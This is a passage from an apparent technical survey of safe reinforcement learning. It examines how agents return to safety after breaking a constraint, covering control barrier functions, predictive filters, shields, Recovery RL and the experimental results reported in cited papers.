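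Two later papers also retain a usable signal after a violation. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations shrink future rewards without resetting the simulator, so the agent keeps collecting data. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts the graded method from *CaT*, partly because that method lets the agent recover instead of stopping it at its first mistake.

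A robot that falls and cannot get up is stuck until someone helps it. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports that 26 of the 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, included a fall, and that 25 of these falls required human help. These figures do not show that safety filters or early termination were to blame, but a robot has to practise from the ground to learn to get up by itself. Researchers who train robots to get up relax the usual termination rules. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) does not end an episode when the robot hits the floor, unless its joints or body exceed a speed limit. *ROOF* (2026), which teaches robots to get up under low obstacles, starts many episodes with the robot lying down. In later training stages, it also switches off some early termination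 so that the robot can continue after a failed attempt.

### What "stuck" can mean

An agent without a useful way back may behave in several ways, and some of them do not look like being stuck at all.

The agent may freeze, which is harmless if its surroundings soon change. In Meng and Kress-Gazit's factory example, an earlier method has the robot wait until an obstacle leaves the aisle. The user must first assume that the obstacle will keep leaving, and if it stays, the robot waits forever.

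The layer may instead *let the unsafe action through*. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this deliberately. It estimates which states are unsafe and which could lead to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. In these states, it ignores the safety cost and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If the corridor's reward were in cell 0, an agent there would stay. Total violations are still proven to grow more slowly than the number of steps, because the agent gradually learns not to enter such states. A good bound on total violations therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will try to leave an unsafe state once it is in one.

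A third possibility is to *repeat a fixed emergency action*, such as braking. This helps only if the action happens to lead towards the safe set. Braking helps a speeding car, but not one stopped on a railway crossing.

Finally, the agent may *move in and out of violation*, like the corridor policy that alternates between cells 0 and 1. Each violation lasts only one step, so this policy would score very well on a test that measures the time to the first return. Researchers also need to check whether the agent stays out of violation.

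### Fallbacks in a simulated cruise control

In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often a filter ran out of admissible actions. Their simulated car had to keep a gap to the car ahead of at least 3 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds, or 33 metres at 20 m/s. Ten times a second, a trained policy proposed how hard to accelerate or brake. The filter predicted the next state using several models of the car. Among the actions that kept a safety margin under all the models, it chose the one closest to the proposal. If it found none, the car braked as hard as possible.

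The researchers examined 180 evaluation runs totaling 90,000 steps. The table compares two versions of the filter, one with a fixed margin and one that adjusted its margin and its set of models during the run.

| | Fixed margin | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the filter fell back on full braking | 1,224 | 1,241 |
| of which no action was admissible | 812 | 808 |
| of which the solver failed | 412 | 433 |
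| Steps with no admissible action that coincided with a gap violation | 439 | 276 |
| Fallback steps with a collision | 0 | 0 |

Fallback was rare, at about 1.4% of steps, but it occurred in 140 of the 180 runs with the fixed margin. On 373 of the 812 steps without an admissible action, the car was still within the gap rule, because the filter required a margin on top of the rule and so could run out of actions before any violation. The other 439 steps were all in the 31 runs in which the car broke the gap rule, an average of about 14 steps per run, or 1.4 seconds of full braking while too close to the car in front.

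The absence of collisions is encouraging, but cruise control is an unusually favourable case because, over a single step, braking harder never makes any of the filter's constraints harder to satisfy. When no action is admissible, full braking is therefore the best action under every model. A robot with obstacles on both sides may have no action that is best for every constraint. The counts also do not show how long each violation lasted or whether the braking ended it.

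A larger comparison in the same paper, which bears on the first premise, covered 2,400 runs under normal conditions and with a heavier car, a slope, or a slope combined with extra weight and weaker controls. A barrier-function filter with one model of the car kept the required gap throughout 1,785 runs (74%), and a filter with eight models did so in 2,375 (99%). There were no collisions with either filter, compared with 904 for the unfiltered policies. Preventive filters fail when conditions change, but better prevention can make failures much rarer.

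### Where the objection holds and where it fails

The objection holds against a layer that gives no output when the agent is outside the feasible set, or that rates all actions there as equally bad. It also holds against a rule that looks only one step ahead when the agent needs more than one step to return. If the violation has destroyed the agent, the objection is true but makes no difference, because the agent can't recover anyway.

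The objection fails where the designers have already decided what the layer should do in an unsafe state. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that normally blocks every action above a fixed level of risk. If that would block all of them, the shield permits the safest one, so the agent can always act. Whether this leads the agent back to safety depends on how the shield measures risk. If it counts only the cells the agent will visit next, "right" is the safest action in cell 0. If it also counts the current cell, all three actions have a risk of 1, so none is safest. The risk estimate in *Recovery RL* has the same problem. Some control barrier functions go further and pull the state back towards the safe set.

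In Meng and Kress-Gazit's own method, a monitor detects that the obstacle has moved, and the software drops the assumption that the obstacle stands still. The software then searches for a new skill that would let the robot complete the task. If it finds none, it reports that the robot cannot recover. In the example, it finds a route through a walkway. The robot is still in the assembly area when the obstacle moves, so this is early recovery rather than re-entry.

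Some shields have a "recovery period", but recovery here means handing control back to the controller, rather than returning the system to safety. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), the shield corrects a controller's faulty output and may then override the controller for at most k steps. If the controller makes a second error during that time, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the critical rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's outputs. In *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019), Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues found that no such shield existed for a drone mission-planning problem. They designed a shield that works with the controller to hand back control as soon as possible and can handle further errors in the meantime. Both shields correct faulty outputs immediately, so their behaviour is well defined after a controller's mistake, but not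 necessarily after wind has blown the drone into a forbidden area.

Even where the objection holds, the designer can keep the preventive layer and give the agent a way back. Adding an entry for cell 0 to the corridor's table leaves the entries for cells 1 to 4 unchanged, so it does not weaken the guarantee inside the winning region.

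## Extending the safety guarantee to states that already violate the constraint

Control theorists reply to this objection that many barrier functions already provide a way back to safety. A shield stored as a table may have no entry for cell 0, but a control barrier function (CBF) is usually a formula, such as h = x for the robot on a line, which still has a value when x is negative. If the filter keeps applying its rule there, the inequality that slows the robot as it approaches the boundary from inside also drives it back from outside.

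### Why the same rule drives the robot back

Inside the safe set, the rule dh/dt ≥ −a·h only limits how fast h may fall. Outside it, h is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and h must rise. With a = 1, the robot on the line must satisfy u ≥ −x. At x = −0.5, it must therefore move right at a speed of at least 0.5. If the task policy proposes −1, the filter changes this to +0.5.

Ames and colleagues state the general result that the safe set is *asymptotically stable* in a region D around it if a sufficiently smooth controller obeys the rule throughout D. This means that a system starting just outside the set stays near it and gets ever closer. They also point out that noise and modelling errors can force a filtered system out of the safe set, even though in theory it never leaves, and that the controller will then drive it back.

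The proof comes from Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. They define a number V that is 0 in the safe set and −h outside it, so V measures the size of the violation. Outside the set, the rule gives

dV/dt = −dh/dt ≤ a·h = −a·V.

V therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−at). Control theorists call such a V a *Lyapunov function*, meaning that it is zero on the target set, and elsewhere it is positive and falls along every path. The inequality guarantees both that a system in the target set stays there (invariance) and that a system outside it moves toward it (convergence).

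The proof needs the rule to hold outside the safe set, and not every barrier method satisfies this. Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary, so it does not constrain a robot at x = −0.5. The older requirement that h never decrease does apply there, but the robot can meet it by standing still. *Reciprocal* barriers, such as B = 1/h, are defined only inside the safe set and grow without bound as the robot nears the boundary. On the line, B is 10 at x = 0.1 and 100 at x = 0.01. Ames and colleagues usually prefer h to B because h is well defined on both sides of the boundary.

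Even among methods based on h, some papers require the inequality only inside the safe set, while *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) requires it at every state. A robot that uses a CBF therefore may or may not have a way to return to the safe set after leaving it.

### Limits of the guarantee

If the task policy keeps pushing left, the filter lets the robot return only as fast as the rule requires. From x = −0.5, its position is then

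x(t) = −0.5·e^(−t).

It is at −0.18 after one second and −0.025 after three, and it never reaches 0. This hardly matters if the constraint is a generous buffer zone, but it matters more if another part of the system waits for h ≥ 0 before handing back control. A task policy that moves the robot toward the safe set avoids the problem. If the policy outputs +0.8, the filter doesn't change it, and the robot crosses the boundary after 0.625 seconds.

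A steady disturbance can stop the system before it reaches the safe set. If wind pushes the robot left at a speed of 0.2 and the filter still applies u = −x, the robot comes to rest at x = −0.2, where the two velocities cancel. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a small persistent disturbance, the system converges to a somewhat larger set, {h ≥ −ε}, where ε grows with the disturbance. If the disturbance is small enough and shrinks to zero as the system nears the safe set, the original guarantee still holds.

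*High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) extends these results to systems in which the action affects h only indirectly. For example, a car's accelerator pedal directly changes its speed, but affects its distance to an obstacle only through that speed. For such systems, designers apply the barrier rule in stages, first to h and then to a second function built from h and its rate of change. The safe set is again asymptotically stable if the set and each stage meet extra conditions.

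A more serious problem is that motors have limits. The robot has a top speed of 1, so the quadratic program has no solution at x = −2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the robot can obey the rule only from x = −1 upwards, which puts x = −2 outside the region D. The designer could choose a = 0.5, which lowers the required speed at x = −2 to 1, but this would slow the return and make the filter stricter inside the safe set. Another option is to cap the requirement at the top speed, so the robot drives at speed 1 until it reaches x = −1 and follows the original rule from there.

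Such changes help only when the system is physically able to return to safety. For the car approaching a wall, h = d − v²/20, so h is −5 at 15 metres and 20 m/s. Full braking only holds h at −5, because the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink equally, and the car hits the wall. The rule has no solution for any choice of *a*.

The car can return to a set only if it has braking power to spare at that set's boundary. Suppose the designer uses h = d − v²/16, which assumes the brakes can manage only 8 m/s² instead of the actual 10. At 20 m/s the car should then be at least 25 metres from the wall. If it is only 22 metres away, h is −3, but full braking initially raises h at 5 metres per second. The car is back at h = 0 after about 0.7 seconds, 10 metres from the wall and travelling at 12.6 m/s. With respect to the wall, this is early recovery, since the car never left the feasible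 set.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a general version of this idea for linear systems. The designer computes a set in which the controller could keep the system even under an artificial disturbance, then shrinks that set. Because the real system doesn't face the artificial disturbance, the controller has spare control effort to bring the system back into the smaller set. However, the certified safe set is smaller, and the filter intervenes more often.

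### Returning by a deadline

To reach the boundary in finite time, the robot has to keep up its speed as the violation gets small. One way is to replace u ≥ −x by u ≥ √|x| whenever x is negative. At x = −0.01, this requires a speed of 0.1 instead of 0.01. From x = −0.5, the robot now returns in 2√0.5 ≈ 1.41 seconds at the latest. More generally, if the rule outside the safe set is dh/dt ≥ c·|h|^q, with c positive and q between 0 and 1, the return takes at most

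T = |h(0)|^(1−q) / (c(1 − q)).

The square-root rule does not solve the motor problem, because it requires a speed of 1.41 at x = −2. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees* that such rules can also cause *chattering*, or rapid switching at the boundary, because the slope of |h|^q becomes infinite there.

Their alternative is to keep the linear rule but aim it at a point beyond the boundary. They choose a margin r > 0 and require

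dh/dt ≥ k(r − h).

The system now approaches h = r without ever reaching it, but it crosses h = 0 on the way, and does so by the deadline T if r ≥ (r − h(0))·e^(−kT). For the robot at x = −2, let r = 2 and k = 0.25. The required speed starts at 0.25 × 4 = 1, the robot's limit, and falls from there. The robot crosses the boundary after 4·ln 2 ≈ 2.8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds at full speed. A larger r with a correspondingly smaller k brings the time closer to 2 seconds. However, the robot cannot settle short of x = 2 while this rule applies, so the designer will probably want to return to the ordinary rule once the robot is inside.

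Li and colleagues also give a condition for choosing r and k so that the rule never requires more than the motors can deliver. The greatest demand between the starting point and the boundary must not exceed the least that the motors can deliver there. In simple cases such as the robot on a line, checking the starting point is enough.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had 6 seconds to enter a disc while avoiding four round obstacles. It succeeded from all 10 random starting positions and stayed within its speed limits. In a separate run with one obstacle, a controller using a fractional-power rule hit the obstacle after about 5 seconds, while the new method avoided it. The robot violated the constraint only in the sense that it had not yet reached the disc, so the test resembles ordinary navigation more than recovery from a dangerous state. The method also requires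 that the action affects h directly, and the paper leaves conflicts between returning to the allowed region and meeting other safety constraints to future work.

Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, have the designer pick in advance a curve that rises from h(0) to 0 at the chosen time, and the controller makes h follow it. For the robot at x = −2 with a deadline of 4 seconds, a straight line means driving at a constant speed of 0.5. With a deadline under 2 seconds, no curve keeps the robot within the speed limit. For deadlines in between, an optimiser can shape the curve to save energy or meet some other goal without exceeding the motor limits.

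Chen and colleagues first tried this on cruise control. The car started 20 metres behind another when the rule required 36, and it had 15 seconds to restore the gap. The new controller restored it exactly at the deadline, with about 25% less accumulated control effort than a fractional-power rule and about 65% less than a "fixed-time" rule, whose time limit does not depend on the starting point. Both alternatives restored the gap sooner. Chen and colleagues describe them as conservative, but an earlier return is safer, and the new controller uses less effort because it leaves the car too close to the one in front for longer. A designer who wants a fast return would need to set an early deadline or include the violation in the objective function.

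The second test was a simulated roundabout with three entries, where cars sometimes entered a new segment already too close to another car for a safe merge. The table gives the average number of time steps per car at which the controller found no conflict-free merging order.

| Response to a violated merging rule | Balanced traffic | Unbalanced traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake as hard as possible | 0.536 | 1.255 | 0.725 |
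| Fractional-power rule | 0.232 | 0.418 | 0.213 |
| Fixed-time rule | 0.518 | 1.000 | 0.450 |
| Exact-time curve | 0.161 | 0.309 | 0.213 |

The exact-time curve did at least as well as the others in all three conditions, though it tied with the fractional-power rule in heavy traffic. Energy use followed a similar pattern. In balanced traffic, it was 1.87 for the exact-time curve, 1.92 for the fractional-power rule and 2.29 for hard braking. The larger gain came from planning a return instead of just braking. No method eliminated all infeasible steps.

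### A return with an imperfect model

All these rules rely on a model of how actions change h, and a wrong model may be the reason the system left the safe set. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026) therefore study a system with unknown parameters that may start outside the safe set and must enter it in finite time, stay there and converge to a goal. In their example, a ground radar turns to cover a new area, suddenly putting a previously safe aircraft in violation.

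One controller estimates the unknown parameters from the system's motion and computes a non-increasing upper bound on the estimation error. It adds a margin proportional to this bound to a fractional-power rule, so that h rises fast enough even if the estimate is as wrong as the bound allows. The guaranteed return time is the same as if the parameters were known, but the controller may need more control effort.

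The test used a simulated point in a plane, with one unknown parameter. The safe set was a disc of radius 1.5, and the point started about 1.9 from the centre, at h = −1.35. Dorsey and colleagues compared their controller with one that knew the true parameter and with a "naive" one that used a wrong value and no margin.

| Controller | First return to the safe set | h after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
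| Knows the parameter | 0.636 s | 1.202 |
| Estimates it, with a margin | 0.528 s | 1.178 |
| Uses a wrong value, no margin | 0.707 s | −5.320 |

The first two controllers returned to the safe set well within the guaranteed 2.324 seconds and stayed there. The naive controller returned only slightly later, but then left again and ended in a much worse violation than the one it started from, so the time to first return would again have been a misleading measure. The estimating controller returned faster than the one given the correct information, probably because its margin made it correct more strongly at the start.

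In a second run that started inside the safe set, the system left the set after 4.54 seconds under the naive controller but stayed inside under the other two. The same modelling error can therefore cause a violation and also interfere with recovery from it.

These are two runs on one artificial system, and the controller received an initial error bound exactly equal to its true error. The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program has a solution at every state. Dorsey and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed, because both the recovery term and the margin increase the control effort needed.

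### Planning through the violation

A predictive filter has a different problem outside the feasible set. It normally searches for a plan that satisfies the constraint at every step and ends in a terminal safe set. No such plan exists from a violating state, because that state already breaks the constraint. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) change the filter so that it can still find a plan when it starts from a violating state.

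The filter first gives every step of the plan a *slack*, the amount by which the planned state may break the constraint, and finds the smallest possible total slack. Because plans can include only actions that the system can carry out, this total measures how much violation is unavoidable. The filter then solves a second problem to pick, from the plans that stay within those slacks, the one whose first action is closest to the task policy's proposal. When violation can be avoided entirely, every slack is zero and the task policy has the same kind of freedom as with an ordinary predictive filter.

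With slack, the filter can always find a plan, but that plan may not lead back to safety. Suppose the best plan contains a violation three steps ahead. One step later, the rest of that plan is still available, with the violation two steps ahead and the same total slack. The filter may also find a new plan that postpones the violation again, so the method doesn't guarantee that the total slack will fall.

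Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraint along the plan, requiring a slightly larger margin at each later step. After the system carries out one step, each remaining planned state is one step earlier in the plan, where the constraint is slightly looser, so any slack that state needed shrinks.

The plan may also be too short to reach the terminal set, so the last state gets its own slack. A barrier function for the terminal set measures this slack, which has a large weight in the total. By the definition of that barrier function, some action always brings the last state closer to the terminal set, so adding that action to the plan reduces the terminal slack. If the weight is large enough, this reduction outweighs any violation that the extra step adds. The minimum total therefore falls at every step outside the target set, which makes it a kind of barrier function, the *predictive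 CBF* of the title.

For example, the robot at x = −2 plans three one-second steps and can move at most 1 per step. The constraint is x ≥ 0 now, x ≥ 0.1 after one step and x ≥ 0.2 after two, and the plan should end at x ≥ 0.5.

| Position now | Best plan | Slacks for now, step 1, step 2 and the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1, 0, 1 | 2, 1.1, 0.2, 0 | 3.3 |
| −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.1 |
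| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the robot can stay within the minimum slacks only by driving right at full speed, so the filter overrides any other action the task policy proposes. In the last row, the robot needs no slack, and the task policy may choose any action that keeps the total slack at zero. The robot returns to the safe set in 2 seconds, the fastest time possible, even though no available action satisfied the rule u ≥ −x where it started.

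In general, the proof guarantees that the state will converge to the target set, but not by a deadline. The target set is slightly smaller than the original feasible set because the constraints are tightened. The proof covers only starting states in a limited region, whose size depends on where the terminal barrier function works. It also assumes that the model is accurate and that no new disturbance occurs during recovery.

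Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on two simulated systems. One was a small unstable linear system with a 20-step plan. The other was a car with a target speed of 5 m/s and a plan of 50 steps of 0.05 seconds each. The car had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line and within 45 degrees of the road's direction. They started both systems at the edge of the region that the theorem covers, and every simulated path they report converged to the target set. This confirms that the region includes states well outside the constraints. However, the simulations used the same model as the filter, so they do not test how well the method tolerates modelling errors.

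The filter must solve two optimisation problems at each step. It can solve the slack problem while the task policy is still computing its proposed action, because the slacks depend only on the current state. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest training a neural network to approximate the predictive CBF when the exact calculation is too slow.

### What a shield's recovery phase limits

The recovery guarantees of shields, by contrast, concern the return of control. *Shield Synthesis* calls its shields *k-stabilizing*, after the limit of k steps on overriding the controller, and illustrates them with a set of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The shield enforces three rules:

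- the two roads never have green at the same time;
- both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches;
- green never passes from one road to the other without a moment when both lights are red.

Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then signals green for both roads. The shield must correct this output before it reaches the lamps, either by keeping only the farm road green or by turning both lights red. Either could have been the intended output, so the shield tracks both possibilities. Suppose the controller's next output gives the highway green. This is illegal straight after a green farm road but legal after two reds, so the shield rules out the first possibility and treats the new output as correct.

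The correction affects how soon the shield can stop overriding the controller. If the shield turns both lights red, it can pass the next output on unchanged, but if it keeps the farm road green, it must override the controller again, because the green light may not switch directly from the farm road to the highway. The synthesis program searches for a strategy that lets the shield stop intervening quickly, starting with k = 1 and increasing k until it finds one. For the traffic lights, it found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second, so this shield changes the output only on the step where the error occurs.

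During this "recovery phase", the lamps never show a forbidden combination. The phase limits how long the shield interferes, and there is no violation in the outside world to recover from. Suppose a wiring fault turns both lamps green, and cars from both roads enter the crossing. The shield can keep sending legal signals, but its model includes only the signals and the emergency input, not the cars. It therefore cannot represent a blocked crossing or plan how to clear it. Even with k = 1, the shield does not guarantee how soon the crossing will be safe again.

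*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to rules about timing, such as a rule that a light must stay on for between 1 and 5 units of time. The paper defines the recovery phase as the time from a violation by the controller until the shield can return full control. One version of the shield guarantees that this phase ends eventually, and another guarantees that it ends within a fixed time.

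Recovery is difficult because the shield can observe the controller's outputs but not its internal state. After an error, the controller may have jumped to the wrong part of its program, reset a clock by mistake or missed a planned reset. The shield tracks a separate model for each possible fault and discards the models that do not fit the controller's later outputs. It returns control when all the remaining models match the shield's record of the current state, including the clocks.

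The guarantee assumes that the controller makes only one temporary error and that one of the fault models describes it. Sometimes no shield can provide this guarantee. If a fault changes a clock that the controller never resets, the shield's time and the controller's time can never match again. The number of fault models can also grow exponentially.

Bloem and colleagues tested timed shields on simulated lines of cars, using the version without a recovery guarantee. Without a shield, the learned controller crashed in 703 of 1,000 runs with two cars and 983 of 1,000 with ten. With a shield, it never crashed. This is strong evidence that the shield prevents crashes in that simulation, but not evidence of how the cars would separate after getting too close, because the shielded cars never did.

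## Giving control to a separate recovery policy

Barrier functions and predictive filters need a formula or model of how actions change the system. Nobody has a reliable one for tasks such as pulling a block out of a stack with a robot arm guided by camera images, so researchers have tried to teach agents corrective behaviour from experience. One popular design uses one policy for the task and another to restore safety, and a rule determines which of them acts at each step.

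The main argument for using two policies is that the two goals often conflict. A single policy trained on both has to trade them off, and the outcome can depend heavily on how the designer weights them. With two policies, each can use a standard learning algorithm and a simple objective. However, a recovery policy is likely to help after a violation only if it has practised in violating states or its objective at least separates good actions from bad ones there. *Recovery RL*, which several later methods build on, meets neither condition.

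### Learning to undo the task

An earlier two-policy method, *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017), had the more practical aim of reducing manual resets. Robots usually learn by repeating a task, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. *Leave no Trace* trains a *forward policy* to attempt the task and a *reset policy* to return to the starting state. The reset policy earns a high reward in states that look like a normal start, such as standing upright for a walking robot.

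The reset policy also works as a safety filter. Before the agent takes a proposed action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability that the agent could still get back. When it is below a threshold, the reset policy takes over immediately (an *early abort*). As the reset policy improves, more states pass the test and the forward policy can explore further.

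Early aborts miss some dangers, especially at first. If the agent enters a state it cannot leave, the episode continues and the reset policy keeps trying to reset it. After N failed attempts, a person performs a "hard reset". A larger N avoids some unnecessary hard resets, but the agent spends longer in states it cannot leave, where it learns nothing.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm that pushed a puck needed half as many hard resets as standard training to reach the same reward. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward.

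The reset policy's objective does favor returning from a forbidden state. Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor normally starts in cell 2, the reset policy earns 1 for arriving there, and the discount factor is 0.9. In cell 0, moving right is worth 0.9 and staying is worth 0.81, so the reset policy learns to leave.

For the same reason, early aborts would not keep the agent out of cell 0. Moving left from cell 1 has a reset value of 0.81, far above a threshold of 0.4, because the agent can easily come back. Eysenbach and colleagues treat an action as safe if the agent can undo it, but many constraints forbid a state even if it is easy to leave. Their tests do not cover such constraints because the unsafe states were irreversible, such as the bottom of the cliff. The hard-reset counts therefore measure how well the agent avoided those states, not whether it could return from one.

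### A risk estimate and a switch

*Recovery RL* drops the requirement to return to the start, which can be impractical or inefficient. A robot that is about to hit an obstacle usually only needs to back away from it.

Training begins with recorded examples of violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the physical robot, they collected 6,000 steps, 649 of which contained violating states. The examples do not have to show the task itself, so a designer could reuse data from other tasks.

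A neural network uses these examples to learn a risk estimate, defined by

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E is the expected value. Q is the discounted probability of a violation if the agent takes action a and then follows its usual mixture of the two policies. With γ = 0.8, moving left in cell 1 of the corridor has a risk of 0.8, because it leads to cell 0, where Q is 1.

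At each step the task policy proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the action's risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. With ε = 0.3, the recovery policy takes over when the task policy proposes "left" in cell 1. The agent can still take "left" in cell 2 if the recovery policy reliably turns it back in cell 1, because the risk of a violation is then close to zero.

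The recovery policy's only objective is to minimise Q, and it has two versions. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest risk. The model-based version learns to predict how actions change the state, and plans several steps ahead for the lowest total risk. Both policies and the risk estimate keep learning from the agent's experience after this initial training.

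Suppose the task policy proposes "left" in cell 1, but the recovery policy takes over and moves the agent right. If the training data record the action as "right", the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes "left", and may keep proposing it. The algorithm therefore *relabels* the step by storing the proposed action, "left", with the actual result.

This approach is the opposite of the advice in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* to credit the action that the agent carried out. The approach treats the recovery policy as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues' proof does with the filter, so it too depends on that policy staying in place.

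### How well it worked

The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks. In two, a point had to move past obstacles. In two others, an agent had to get through a maze, using only images in one of them. In the last two, a robot had to lift one block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of them a second arm moved through the workspace. The researchers compared the method with an algorithm that ignored the constraint and five that built it into the training of a single policy, one of which also rejected risky actions. They trained each method ten times per task.

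The score was the number of successes so far divided by the number of violations so far, with 1 added to both. *Recovery RL*'s 2- to 20-fold advantage in simulation refers to this score. When violations are rare, a single violation can halve the score. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and 50.5 with one. Still, the method usually completed about as many tasks as the best alternative, with fewer violations. The main exception was the block task with the moving arm, where it completed fewer tasks. On both block tasks, only the model-based version clearly beat the alternatives.

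The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles. The threefold advantage in this test comes from a comparison with only two alternatives, with three runs of each method.

The researchers also removed parts of the method on the simpler block task:

- Without the recorded violations, performance fell sharply, although 1,000 recorded steps worked nearly as well as 20,000.
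- Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.
- When the recovery policy and risk estimate stopped learning after the initial training, performance fell much less.

The next table shows how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. It omits the two obstacle tasks, where violations were rare.

| | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
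| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Physical robot | 0% | – |

In most of the simulated tasks, failures usually occurred because the agent switched to the recovery policy too late or the recovery policy chose bad actions. The researchers find this encouraging, because an agent that can detect danger could call a human supervisor instead. On the physical robot, however, the risk estimate was below the threshold at every violation, so the robot would never have called a supervisor.

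### Why the estimate gives no direction back

Letting the episodes continue after a violation would not have been enough to teach the agent a way out, as the formula shows when c = 1:

Q(s, a) = 1 + (1 − 1)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)] = 1.

In cell 0, "left", "stay" and "right" all have a risk of 1, so minimising Q does not favour "right", the action that leads out. A neural network will not output exactly 1 for all three, but any differences are fitting errors and don't show which action to take. The switching rule makes this worse by keeping the recovery policy in control for as long as the violation lasts, since 1 is above any useful threshold. The task policy might have left the cell by chance on its way to the reward.

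The model-based version could partly avoid this problem because it adds up the risk over a whole plan. Staying in cell 0 for three steps has a total risk of 3, while moving right and then staying in cell 1 has a total of about 1. But the planner can use this difference only if it correctly predicts what its actions do in forbidden states, which it has little chance to learn when every episode stops at the first violation.

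*Recovery RL* includes no tests that began after a violation, and it leaves for future work the settings where violations may not be catastrophic.

### Two less favourable comparisons

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, came closer to testing re-entry, though that was not their purpose. They adapted the method for simulated driving and found that the car could not learn to drive well if every violation ended the episode, so they let episodes continue but kept the formula for Q. Such estimates tend to grow too large, and the factor (1 − c) limits this by stopping Q from rising above 1. Without the factor, Q would count the violating steps still to come and so favour leaving early.

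In the simpler task, the car earned reward for driving along a road and violated the constraint whenever it went faster than 1.5 metres per second. This violation does not harm the car, which can easily end it by slowing down. The table gives the average number of violating steps per episode. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps in this task and up to 1,000 in a more realistic simulator, where the violations were collisions and leaving the road.

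| | Speed limit | Realistic driving |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery policy | 187.1 | 14.2 |
| Correcting each action with a linear cost model | 76.3 | 12.9 |
| One policy, constraint on average cost | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| One policy, separate constraint for each state | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| One policy, fixed penalty | 5.4 | 4.3 |

The version with a recovery policy had the most violations on both tasks, although it reached its destination most often in the realistic simulator, in 78% of runs. Zhang and colleagues think errors in the risk estimate were probably the main cause of the violations. The flat formula is another plausible explanation, particularly for the speed task. A car well above the limit will still be speeding after one step of braking, so braking and accelerating both have a risk of 1.

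The comparison was somewhat unfair to the method, because Zhang and colleagues left out the training on recorded violations that mattered so much in the original tests. The totals also combine how often the car started speeding with how long it took to slow down, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. We could tell from a test that started the car above the limit and timed its return.

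Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, compared the recovery method with four others on balancing tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. They designed three of the four tasks so that the highest rewards lay close to the safety boundary. The recovery method was given 40,000 extra steps of recorded data, yet on three tasks it had about as many unsafe runs as SAC, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism. On the fourth, which rewarded swinging the pole as far as possible, it had more unsafe runs than SAC and failed to learn the task.

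Luo and Ma's own method, which learns a barrier function together with a model of the system, had no violations in any of its four runs per task. They chose tasks that suited their question, each with only two to four state variables. Even so, the results suggest that a learned recovery policy may add little protection when the task keeps drawing the agent towards the boundary. Violations ended the episode here too, so the comparison covers only recovery that starts before a violation.

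### A backup policy with a probability bound

Some later methods keep the two policies but replace the learned risk estimate with a test that supports a proof of safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes that the designer supplies a simple backup policy and an invariant set of states that this policy never leaves. The agent learns how its actions change the state using *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.

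The shield works like a predictive filter, with the backup policy as the escape manoeuvre and the invariant set as the terminal safe set. Unlike a predictive filter, it calculates a region for each of N simulated steps that should contain the true state with probability at least 1 − εₜ. The shield allows the proposed action only if all these regions lie inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the invariant set.

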